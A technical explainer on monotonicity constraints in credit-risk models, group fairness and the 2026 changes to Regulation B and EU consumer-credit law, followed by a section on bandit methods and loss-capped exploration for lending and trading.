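*Monotonicity* means that a score never moves in the wrong direction when one input rises. Let a be the number of payments an applicant made 30 to 59 days late, b the number made 60 to 89 days late, and R(a, b) the risk score with everything else held fixed. A higher R means a higher probability of default. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) defines three properties, stated below for whole numbers of payments and every c of 1 or more.

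| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Individual monotonicity | R(a + c, b) ≥ R(a, b) and R(a, b + c) ≥ R(a, b) |
| Weak pairwise monotonicity | R(a, b + c) ≥ R(a + c, b) whenever a = b |
| Strong pairwise monotonicity | R(a, b + c) ≥ R(a + c, b) for every a and b |

Both pairwise conditions require a longer delay to count at least as heavily as a shorter one, but the weak condition requires this only for applicants with equal numbers of each. That isn't enough for late payments, as one of Chen and Ye's own models shows. The model adds up the following amounts.

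| Number of late payments | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days late | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days late | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 or more days late | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The model satisfies the weak condition but can still penalize an applicant for paying sooner. If an applicant already has one late payment in each of the two longer categories and is 40 days late with another, paying today adds 0.8 and brings the total to 3.9. Waiting until day 60 adds only 0.3, because it is the second late payment in that category, and brings the total to 3.4. The scale is the logarithm of the odds of default, so the model puts the odds about 65% higher if the applicant pays today, which strong pairwise monotonicity rules out.

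The weak condition suits other comparisons better. One recent credit inquiry should count at least as much as one old one. But it isn't obvious whether five recent inquiries are worse than two recent and three old ones, and a lender has little reason to require the model to rank them in a particular order.

### Scores that are monotone by construction

Boosted tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are a common way to build such scores. The training software rejects any split on the number of late payments that would give the group with more late payments a lower predicted risk. It also stops later splits from reversing that order. If the other inputs stay the same, more late payments therefore never lower any tree's output, so they never lower the sum.

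An *additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds the results, like the table above. If none of the curves ever falls, the model satisfies individual monotonicity. The weak pairwise condition also requires the curve for longer delays to be at least as steep as the curve for shorter delays at each count.

Strong pairwise monotonicity is much harder to fit into this form. In the table, a second payment 60 to 89 days late adds 0.3, so no payment 30 to 59 days late could add more than 0.3, even for someone with a clean record. Chen and Ye prove that if the effect of further long delays fades to zero, as it often does in practice, the shorter delays can have no effect. They solved this with a single network that takes all three counts together. For the applicant above, it gives 3.1 for paying now and 3.2 for waiting.

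Recoding the inputs is a simpler solution. Suppose the model receives separate counts of payments at least 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late. Letting a payment slide from day 40 to day 60 leaves the first count unchanged and raises the second by one. If the score never falls when any of these counts rises, paying later can never help the borrower. Ordinary constraints on single inputs are then enough to guarantee strong pairwise monotonicity, even in an additive model.

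Neural networks can also be made monotone by construction by allowing no negative weights. But Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network of this kind is always convex, so each further late payment would have to add at least as much risk as the one before. In the table, the second late payment adds less risk than the first. Later designs avoid the convexity restriction by mixing different activation functions, according to the survey of methods in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026).

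### Training, verifying and raising the penalty

Liu and colleagues put no such restriction on the weights. Their method trains an ordinary relu network and checks it afterwards:

1. Train the network on its usual loss plus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the average squared size of any downward slope, measured at 1,024 random points.
2. Use a solver to find the lowest slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs.
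3. If the lowest slope is zero or more, stop. Otherwise multiply λ by ten and return to step 1.

Suppose the risk score for a customer m months behind is

R = 0.5·relu(m) − 0.7·relu(m − 3).

The slope is 0.5 up to three months and −0.2 after that, which reproduces the dip in the Taiwan data. The solver finds the −0.2 slope, so the network fails. If retraining with a larger λ changes 0.7 to 0.4, the lowest slope becomes 0.1 and the network passes. A larger network needs the case splitting described in the previous section.

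The search has to vary several inputs together. Liu and colleagues found a network that looked monotone around one person's record when they changed each input separately, but violated monotonicity when they changed several at once. A chart of the score against one input at a time, an obvious thing to show a reviewer, would not have revealed this.

Verification took less than four seconds for networks with 100 neurons in the first layer, but exact answers become impractical at around a thousand. For deeper networks, the method splits the network into two-layer blocks and requires each block to be monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but it rejects some monotone networks that contain non-monotone blocks.

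Chen and Ye use a similar loop for their grouped network, but they measure the penalty on a grid of points and acknowledge that no certification method yet covers all three kinds of monotonicity. This matters less for late payments, because a lender can check all 729 combinations if each of the three counts runs from zero to eight.

Sharma and Wehrheim's method can check a credit score bought from a supplier without access to the model's weights. It trains a decision tree to imitate the supplier's model, uses a solver to find violations in the tree, and tries those cases on the real model. Across 90 models, it found violations more effectively than random testing. If the search finds none, the supplier's model may still have some, because the tree is only an imitation.

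### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Credit researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 50%. The table shows results from both of Chen and Ye's papers. They prepared the American data separately for each paper.

| Model | Taiwan | Give Me Some Credit (2022) | Give Me Some Credit (2023) |
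|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 77.9% | – |
| Unconstrained neural network | 78.9% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Unconstrained additive model | 78.9% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| Additive, individual and weak pairwise | 79.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Grouped, with strong pairwise | – | – | 80.2% |

The constrained models did at least as well as the unconstrained ones. The gains of a few tenths of a point are too small to count as improvements, since the Taiwan test set had only about 1,600 defaulters, but there is no sign that the constraints hurt performance. By contrast, leaving out the applicant's age, which Chen and Ye did to avoid discrimination, lowered the neural network's performance by more than a point on the American data in 2022.

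Liu and colleagues tested their method on about 70,000 Lending Club loans. They required that the predicted default risk never fall as bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio increased, and never rise as credit score, income or length of employment increased. Their network classified 65.2% of the loans correctly, compared with 63.7% for monotone boosted trees and 65.1% for a network with non-negative weights. The test included only monotone models, so it doesn't measure how much the constraint reduced accuracy.

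A monotone score can still be wrong, because a flat curve counts as monotone. In the Taiwan data, the constraint removed the dip but left the curve almost flat beyond two months, so customers two and four months behind got nearly the same score, which Chen and Ye call undoubtedly incorrect. A lender that wants four months to count for more than two has to require a minimum slope.

### Histories over time

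Many lenders have a monthly history for each customer, such as the share of the credit limit used. They often reduce it to a few statistics, for example the six-month average, the highest value and the number of months above 90%, and feed these to monotone boosted trees. None of these statistics can fall when one month's figure rises, so the whole calculation is monotone. A statistic such as the change since last month would break monotonicity, because raising last month's figure lowers the change.

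These lenders already have the guarantee, so Tan argued in October 2026 that a new monotone model should be compared with another monotone model rather than an unconstrained one, to test whether learning a summary of the history works better than using statistics an analyst chose. Tan's learned model keeps two numbers, a running average that gives recent months more weight and the highest level so far.

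The learned model did about as well as the hand-made statistics in ordinary conditions. When the analyst's averages discounted older months at the wrong rate, the hand-made statistics lost up to 1.9 points of AUC. The learned model could reproduce averages, totals and counts almost perfectly, but it was worse at measuring the longest run of consecutive bad months and much worse at identifying what happened early in the history.

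All of Tan's data are synthetic and come from processes designed to be monotone, so they can't show how much a real lender would gain or whether real borrowers' risk rises with every monthly figure. Tan also says that requiring monotonicity in each month's figure is a choice, not a regulatory requirement.

### Monotone scores and unequal approval rates

Monotonicity applies to comparisons between applicants who differ only in their credit records. It doesn't restrict how approval rates differ between groups. Suppose a lender earns £900 on a repaid loan and loses £6,000 on a default, as in the first section, and receives 100 applications from each of two groups.

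| Late payments | Default probability | Expected profit per loan | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | £624 | 60 | 40 |
| One | 8% | £348 | 20 | 20 |
| Two or more | 16% | −£204 | 20 | 40 |

The lender approves everyone with at most one late payment. The rule is monotone, ignores group membership and earns an expected £76,320. It approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Even among applicants who would repay, it approves about 82% in group A and 63% in group B.

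A lender that wants to limit the gap can treat fairness as a constraint on training:

minimise L(θ) subject to | P(approve | A) − P(approve | B) | ≤ ε.

Here L is the prediction loss, θ is the model's parameters and ε is the largest gap the lender will accept. Approval is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient for training, so software usually replaces it with a smooth approximation. Training can then enforce the limit with a multiplier, as it does for constrained trading policies. The lender could instead limit the gap among applicants who would repay, but it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

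In the example, suppose the lender sets ε at 10 percentage points and the rule may use only late payments. The cheapest solution is to approve half of the applicants with two or more late payments, chosen at random. Approval rates rise to 90% and 80%, and expected profit falls by £6,120. Approving ten extra applicants from group B alone would cost only £2,040, but the rule would then have to use group membership, which American law forbids if the groups differ by race or sex.

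A better model may avoid the cost. Suppose rent payment records split each group's applicants with two or more late payments in half, with a 10% default probability in one half and 22% in the other. Approving the safer half again gives rates of 90% and 80%, but this time profit rises by £6,300. The gap shrinks because the rent records identify good borrowers who could not be identified from the late-payment count, and more of them are in group B.

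Lenders call such models *less discriminatory alternatives*. To find one, a lender typically trains many versions with different inputs, settings and fairness penalties, discards those that predict noticeably worse, and picks the remaining version with the smallest gap between groups. That gap will look smaller than it is, because the version with the smallest measured gap was probably chosen partly by chance. With 400 applicants in each group, an estimated gap has a margin of error of about six points. The lender should therefore measure the gap again on fresh data. American lenders outside the mortgage market rarely have applicants' race on file and have to estimate it from details such as surname and address.

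### Reasons for refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, also gives refused applicants a right to know the specific principal reasons. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send its decision, and must either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, confirmed that the duty applies when a lender uses machine learning, as Chen and Ye (2022) noted. The Bureau rewrote other parts of the regulation in 2026 but left the notice requirement alone, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the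 changes.

Additive models make the reasons for a denial easy to find because each input contributes separately to the total. The lender can compare an applicant's contributions with those of people it narrowly approved and report the largest differences. Without monotonicity, a lender might have to give an absurd reason, such as that the applicant would have scored better by paying later.

Reasons are harder to rank when a model combines inputs. Chen and Ye's grouped network gives a score of 3.2 to an applicant with two payments 60 to 89 days late and one more than 90 days late. Removing the two less overdue payments would lower the score by 1.0, and removing the most overdue one would lower it by 0.9. The remaining 1.3 comes from the overlap between them, and different methods divide it differently. In practice, CFPB examiners told some lenders to test and validate how they selected reasons,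 according to a legal summary on LexBlog.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

A *disparate-impact* claim challenges a neutral practice because of its unequal effect and doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. From 1977, Regulation B said that Congress intended this approach, which it called the effects test, to apply to credit. Under its official commentary, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means couldn't reasonably meet as well. The lender in the example could have defended its late-payment rule as a way to control losses, but would have struggled to do so once someone pointed out the rent records.

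The CFPB removed the effects test, or disparate impact test, from Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but, in the Bureau's view, lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other laws. The earlier rule had relied on congressional reports to support the test. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

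Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Housing groups and two companies that analyse lending models filed the first on 27 May in Washington. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule remains in force as of early December 2026.

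Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. Mortgage lenders can face them under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows such claims. The change mainly affects credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). State laws also still apply. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites New Jersey rules and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender over its AI models. A national card issuer that stopped measuring approval gaps in July would therefore take a legal risk in several states.

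### Automated assessment in the European Union

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. If a lender assesses an applicant by automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. The intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. A lender that refuses an application must say if it used automated processing. Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks to assess applicants.

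EU data-protection law adds to these rights. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 it held that a person is entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A monotone additive score suits such an account because a short table, like the one for late payments, can show each input's effect. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply separately.

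European law also keeps the effects-based approach that the CFPB has dropped. A neutral practice counts as indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin or sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

### The dispute over group fairness

Supporters of group constraints argue that a rule against intentional discrimination can't cover most learned models, because a network may pick up a proxy for race from thousands of inputs without anyone intending it. Critics of the change told Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) that lenders also guard their models as trade secrets, so statistics on outcomes may be the only way to detect the problem. Rouzer's announcement says that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than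 to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. The announcement comes from an organisation representing the plaintiffs, and the gap alone doesn't show its cause.

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that Congress banned unequal treatment, not unequal results. Plaintiffs challenging the revised ECOA rule reply that the Supreme Court found the phrase "on the basis of" compatible with disparate impact in employment law, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Opponents also argue that lenders can't tell in advance which statistical gap will lead to a claim. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, said the new rule would reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging innovative credit programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*.

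Opponents can also argue that forcing the gap to shrink may hurt the people it is meant to help. In the example, approving applicants at random adds 30 loans and about five defaults, three of them in group B. Borrowers who default end up with a damaged credit record as well as a debt. Supporters can answer that about 25 of the 30 would repay, and that the original rule rejected them all.

The two sides are partly asking for different kinds of equality. The late-payment rule treats people with the same record alike, and the record predicts default equally well in both groups, but the rule approves a smaller share of good borrowers in group B than in group A. When default rates differ between groups, a lender generally can't have both a score that implies the same default risk in each group and equal approval rates among good borrowers. Mathematics can show what is lost with each choice, but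 the lender or legislator has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

The case for searching for a better model is stronger than that for a fixed limit on the gap, because a search doesn't require the lender to make loans it expects to lose money on. According to LexBlog's summary, the CFPB used to press lenders to search in this way. The two companies in the first lawsuit have a commercial interest in such work, since one sells software for reducing bias in credit models. The new rule may make a search riskier, because its commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies when a lender intends to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. A lender has a good defense if it adds rent records because they predict default, but it may not if it adds them only to raise a group's approval rate.

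## Learning from new trades and loans within a loss budget

A lender can use rent records to find good borrowers only if it knows how people with those records repay. It has no repayment data on the kinds of applicants it has always refused, just as a trading firm has no results for order sizes it has never sent. *Exploration* means taking an action to learn its result. In finance, this can cost the firm money and harm borrowers. An *exploration budget* caps how much the learner may lose by exploring, compared with a policy the firm already trusts.

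### Selective labels

A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts, a problem known as *selective labels*. Repayment outcomes can therefore be missing for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. The default rate among borrowers was 16%. If LendingClub had accepted everyone, the rate could have been between 2% (if every rejected applicant had repaid) and 89% (if none had).

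Suppose a lender's model gives people without a credit history a 25% chance of default when the true figure is 8%. The lender rejects them all, so next year's training data contains none of them and the estimate stays at 25%. If the estimate were too low instead, the lender would approve the loans, see the defaults and correct the estimate.

Scoring the rejected applicants with the same model can't reveal the error. *AI-BAAM* (2025) trained a credit model on approved small businesses in Malaysia and applied it to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, and the paper took this as evidence that the rejections reflected real credit risk. But the model had learned only from businesses that passed the earlier screening, and nobody knows whether the 264 would have repaid.

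Under two assumptions, statistical methods can estimate how often rejected applicants would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses both to get exact answers. The first is that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded details would repay at the same rate. This fails if loan officers relied on information that isn't in the data, such as an interview. The second is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, which a fixed cut-off rules out.

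A lender with several loan officers may already have some of the missing outcomes, because lenient officers approve people whom strict ones reject. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tested this with ten simulated officers and a home-loan dataset. A method that only put bounds on the missing outcomes did better than one that tried to estimate them exactly. No such method can help with applicants whom every officer rejects, so the lender needs test loans to learn about them.

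### The bank-loan problem

A *bandit problem* is a series of choices in which the learner sees only the result of the option it picked. The main bandit methods for lending date from 2018 to 2024, and researchers tested them in simulations or on stored data, not on live applicants.

Achab, Clémençon and Garivier (2018), in *Profitable Bandits*, studied a lender that chooses which categories of applicant to fund. If a borrower who defaults repays nothing, lending at an interest rate ρ is profitable when the repayment probability exceeds 1/(1 + ρ), or 83% at 20% interest. They proved that any strategy that learns reliably has to make some loans to unprofitable categories. Over a large number of rounds T, with one applicant per category each round, the minimum is about

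log T / d, where d = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here p is the category's true repayment rate and q is the break-even rate. If 75% repay and the break-even rate is 83.3%, this comes to about 410 loans over 10,000 rounds. A category closer to break-even needs more loans because it is harder to tell from a profitable one.

Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, assigned a reward of 1 for a repaid loan, −1 for a default and 0 for a rejection. Their method, PLOT, gives some rejected applicants a second look:

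1. Train a neural network on past borrowers and their outcomes.
2. Pick a random few of the new applicants whom the network would reject.
3. Add them to the data as if they had repaid, and train a copy of the network on the result.
4. Approve the applicants whom the copy predicts will repay.
5. Record the real outcomes of the approved loans and discard the invented ones.

If many similar borrowers have defaulted, one invented repayment barely changes the copy, and the lender still rejects the applicant. If the lender has seen few similar people, the invented repayment can change the decision to an approval.

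PLOT matched or beat the alternatives in tests of 2,000 rounds with 32 cases each, averaged over five runs. It was three to five times more likely to overturn a wrong rejection than a correct one. But the tasks were to identify people with incomes above $50,000, customers who would respond to a bank's marketing, and images of the digit 5. None of the three datasets recorded loan repayment. The tests also penalized optimism lightly, because a bad acceptance lost only as much as a good one earned. For the lender in the first section, a default costs almost seven times what a repaid loan earns.

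In *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that PLOT accepts too many bad cases. Their method, AdOpt, replaces the random choice in step 2 with a second classifier, trained to represent the data in a way that hides the differences between past borrowers and new applicants. On the income data, this classifier found 83% of the good cases, compared with 59% for an ordinary classifier, but only 31% of the cases it picked were good, compared with 78% for the ordinary one. AdOpt therefore keeps PLOT's retraining step as a filter. Over 25 runs, AdOpt had significantly lower *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible decisions, than PLOT on all four datasets. Two of these covered credit, but they had an outcome for every person, so they left out people whom lenders had actually refused.

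*Thompson sampling* explores by drawing at random from the estimates that fit the data so far. Suppose a lender estimates the default rate at 15% in one group, give or take 2 points, and at 20% in a less familiar group, give or take 8. If the errors are normally distributed, the lender draws a lower rate for the second group about 27% of the time, and then favours that group. As results come in, the estimates tighten and such draws become rarer.

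*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a *greedy* lender, which always picks the applicants who look best, and with information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected cost of each loan against how much its outcome would teach. In each round, 100 new applicants arrived and the lender made ten loans. A repaid loan earned 0.2 and a default lost 0.8. About 27% of applicants would default, so lending at random lost money. All the lenders used logistic regression.

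| Simulated applicants | Best method |
|---|---|
| One group, logistic regression fits | Greedy |
| Four groups, logistic regression fits | Information-directed sampling, then Thompson sampling |
| Four groups, logistic regression doesn't fit | Greedy, but every method lost money |

When there was only one group, new applicants varied enough for the greedy lender to learn from, but when there were four groups with separate default patterns, the lender settled too early on a poor choice of group. Exploring more didn't help when the model couldn't represent the real pattern, so a lender should check that its model fits before it pays for test loans.

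### When to stop testing a group

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best policy for a group whose members all look alike. After n results, let p be the estimated repayment rate, c the break-even rate and γ the discount on future profit. The value of continuing to lend is

p − c + γ [ p V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) V(after a default) ],

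where V is the value of the lender's position after the next result. The lender should continue while this total is positive. The first part, p − c, is the expected profit on the next loan. The rest is the value of later loans, made with a better estimate. A lender should therefore accept some expected losses early on, when each result can still change the estimate a good deal, and become stricter as results accumulate.

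Once the lender stops lending to a group, it gets no more results, so its estimate never changes and it never starts again. Even the best policy can permanently reject a profitable group after an unlucky start. Whether it does depends on how heavily the lender discounts future profit. Wei also proved that a lender maximising its average profit over an unlimited future should always accept applicants with some positive probability. A lender that cares mostly about the next few years can have a sound commercial reason to give up on a group that a regulator with a longer view would want it to keep testing. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) likewise concludes that lending policies should not entirely neglect any part of the applicant population.

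### A budget measured against the existing policy

None of these methods caps the cost of learning. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a cap by comparing the learner with a *baseline*, the policy that the firm uses already. If rₛ is the learner's reward at step s and bₛ is the baseline's, the condition is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₜ) for every t.

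The learner's total may never fall more than a fraction α below the baseline's. The budget at any moment is the learner's total minus (1 − α) times the baseline's total. Using the baseline adds to the budget, and a costly experiment reduces it.

Suppose a lender's existing policy earns £2 million a month and the lender sets α at 2%. Its budget for the first month is £40,000. It wants to offer £1,000 test loans to people it now rejects, on which it would earn £120 from a borrower who repays and lose £600 on one who defaults. If 25% default, the average result is

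0.75 × £120 − 0.25 × £600 = −£60.

The number of loans the budget covers depends on how much the lender knows about that default rate.

| What the lender can assume | Expected loss per loan | Loans covered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone might default | £600 | 66 |
| At most 41% default | £174 | 230 |
| 25% default | £60 | 666 |

The middle row shows what the lender could assume if 15 of its first 60 test loans had defaulted. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then puts the true default rate at no more than 41% with 95% confidence. If the lender checks repeatedly as results arrive, it needs a wider margin.

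Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, makes this calculation at every step. It picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, then uses pessimistic estimates to check whether the total could fall below the floor. If it could, the algorithm uses the baseline instead. In their comparison, building up a large enough budget before exploring multiplies the regret, while Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount to it.

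Their condition applies to expected rewards, so the lender's actual losses may be higher than the condition allows. If the lender makes all 666 loans, the expected loss is £39,960, but the actual loss exceeds £40,000 about half the time. With 400 loans, the expected loss is £24,000, and the chance of exceeding the budget is about 0.5% if defaults are independent. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the condition to realised rewards, which is closer to what a finance director would want.

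### A condition at every step

Unused room in a cumulative budget carries over, so a lender that makes no test loans for eleven months could lose £480,000 on them in December and still satisfy the condition. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead requires rₜ ≥ (1 − α)bₜ at each step. If a step is a month, the lender can never plan to lose more than £40,000 in one month. But if a step is a single application, the condition forbids the test loans. The existing policy rejects these applicants and earns nothing from them, so the floor is zero, and a loan with an expected loss of £60 falls below it. A monthly condition alongside the cumulative one would allow the tests and prevent the December loss.

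A firm can also cap a separate cost at every step, such as the expected price impact of each order. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, show that the learner then needs to know a safe action from the start, since even its first choice must meet the limit. Their bound on regret grows with

(1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀),

where τ is the cost limit, c₀ and r₀ are the safe action's cost and reward, and 1 is the highest possible reward. If the limit is 10p a share, a trusted execution algorithm that costs 6p leaves 4p of room and one that costs 9p leaves only 1p. With equal rewards, the ratio is four times as large in the second case, so a baseline close to the limit makes safe learning slow.

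The learner may also have to estimate the costs it must keep within limits. Das, Azize and Basu proved in *Safely Optimal* (2026) that identifying the exact best policy is then statistically unstable. For example, when the best policy lies right on a limit, a tiny change in the estimated cost decides whether the firm may use it. They instead look for a safe policy within a small margin ε of the best. Their method, PRUNE, is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the required confidence rises, the number of tests it uses approaches the theoretical minimum.

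### From simulator to live trading

A trading firm can learn a good deal before it risks any money.

| Stage | What it tests | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Behaviour in conditions the firm can model | Anything the model leaves out |
| Historical replay | Decisions at real past prices | The market's reaction to the firm's orders |
| Paper trading | Live data, delays and software faults | The same reaction, and whether orders would fill |
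| Small-capital pilot | Real fills and costs | The effect of full-sized orders |

A simulator that leaves out costs can make a bad policy look profitable. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a currency simulator that charges for the spread between buying and selling prices, commission, slippage and overnight financing, and closes positions when the trader's collateral runs short. The policy receives prices at the end of one hour and trades at the start of the next, so it can't use future information. One version of the policy returned 57%, but Saidd measured this on the training data and makes no claim about other periods.

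Historical replay can't show how the market would have responded to the firm's own orders. Suppose a policy sells 500,000 shares in 50 equal slices, and each slice lowers the price by 0.1p for the rest of the sale. The average share then sells for 2.45p less than it would without this effect, which costs the firm £12,250 in total. The replay omits this cost because its prices come from a day when the sale didn't happen. Training on the replay therefore doesn't reward selling more slowly, even if that would let the price recover.

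A firm can also misjudge policies when it compares them using past data. Rawat simulated a shop that sets discounts, then tried to rank six policies from the shop's records. When the records came from a single policy that chose discounts at random, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance was −0.04. It rose to 0.70 when they came from seven different past policies. The best policy offered no discounts, so customers came to expect full prices, which rarely happened in the random policy's records. Similarly, a firm may learn little about an aggressive execution algorithm from a patient one's records.

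Paper trading uses live prices and imaginary money, as in the month-long test of five language models described earlier, so its orders don't move the market either. A pilot with real money executes real trades, but it may need many orders to detect an improvement. If costs vary by 30 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) from order to order, detecting a saving of one basis point takes about 14,000 orders under each policy, at the usual standards of statistical confidence. The cost of selling 1,000 shares at a time is also a poor guide to the cost of selling 500,000, so the firm should raise the order size in stages and compare costs at each one.

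### What firms have confirmed about live use

There is little public evidence of reinforcement learning in live trade execution. In a survey, Rawat found that a 2006 study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues, which used a year and a half of millisecond data from Nasdaq, was a historical backtest. None of the field deployments in the survey is a trade execution system, and many papers that describe their results as real-world report only simulations or backtests. Live systems may still exist, since Rawat leaves most of the trading literature to another survey and trading firms have reason to keep successful systems secret.

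The closest well-documented case is Meta's system for bidding in advertising auctions. Meta considered an undertrained policy too dangerous for live auctions, where even slightly poor bids could lose millions of dollars within hours, so it added small random changes to its existing system's bids on a fraction of its traffic for two weeks. This lowered performance on that traffic by about 0.5%. Meta then trained a policy offline on the results and used it only to tune the existing system, which improved performance by about 0.17%. If the two percentages measure the same thing, the gain would offset the loss from exploration in about six weeks on the same amount of traffic.

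### When the assumptions fail

The budget is accurate only if the firm's estimate of the baseline's reward is accurate. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) first assumes that the firm knows the baseline's expected reward, then shows how to estimate it from data. But a lender that measured its £2 million a month during a boom may earn only £1.5 million a month in a normal year, which makes its true budget £30,000. Returning to the baseline may not refill the budget at once, because exploration can leave the learner in a state where even the baseline does badly, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. For example, a card issuer that experiments with higher limits still has the larger balances after it returns to its old policy.

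Defaults also take months to appear, whereas PLOT assumes immediate feedback. Suppose the lender learns nothing about its test loans for a year. It would have to allow for a £600 loss on each one during that year, and could make about 800 loans before seeing the first result. If the test was a mistake, all 800 borrowers would already have their loans. Making fewer loans at first and waiting for the results would slow the learning but limit the damage.

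Conditions can change while the lender waits. If a recession raised the default rate on the 400 test loans from 25% to 40%, the expected loss would rise from £24,000 to £67,200. The recession would also break the independence assumption, because it would affect many borrowers at once. Applicants may also respond to the lending rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this case, in which each new model changes both who applies and whose repayment the lender sees.

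The hardest assumption to drop is that the firm can recover from any mistake. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) note that methods with a safe baseline usually assume that no single step can do unlimited damage and that the baseline stays within the limit by a known margin. They studied a learner that can act or abstain, where acting can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. They proved that if extreme cases are common enough, a learner that always acts on the first case can have an infinite expected loss. If every case is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero.

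Their own algorithm acts only in cases close enough to familiar ones, and abstains wherever the results so far show that acting does harm. It assumes that similar cases have similar results, which can be false in markets when a small price move triggers a forced sale. It also assumes that abstaining costs nothing, but a trader who already holds a position can lose money by doing nothing. A firm can avoid unlimited losses more simply by restricting what a pilot may trade. Losses from selling uncovered call options have no limit, for example, but a pilot that only buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than its capital.

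### Is it fair to lend to people who may default?

The £40,000 budget includes only the lender's losses. If the lender made all 666 test loans, about 167 people would default, and they would be harmed by an experiment that mainly benefits the lender and future applicants. These borrowers probably wouldn't know they were in an experiment. They would also be people whom lenders already refuse, and who are often short of money.

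Refusing to make test loans also harms applicants who would have repaid, though nobody can identify them. If the group's true default rate were 8%, 92 of every 100 applicants rejected would have repaid. The applicants have asked for the loans, and about 500 of the 666 would repay even if the default rate were 25%.

A test loan is justified only when there is real doubt about whether the group is worth lending to. In the example, lending breaks even at a default rate of 16.7%. If 15 of the first 60 borrowers default, luck could still explain it, since a group exactly at break-even would do at least that badly about 7% of the time. If 60 of the first 240 default, that chance is below one in a thousand. Lending to the other 426 would then expose people to harm and teach the lender almost nothing, even though it would stay within the budget. The lender should therefore cap its losses and also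 set a rule for stopping based on the evidence.

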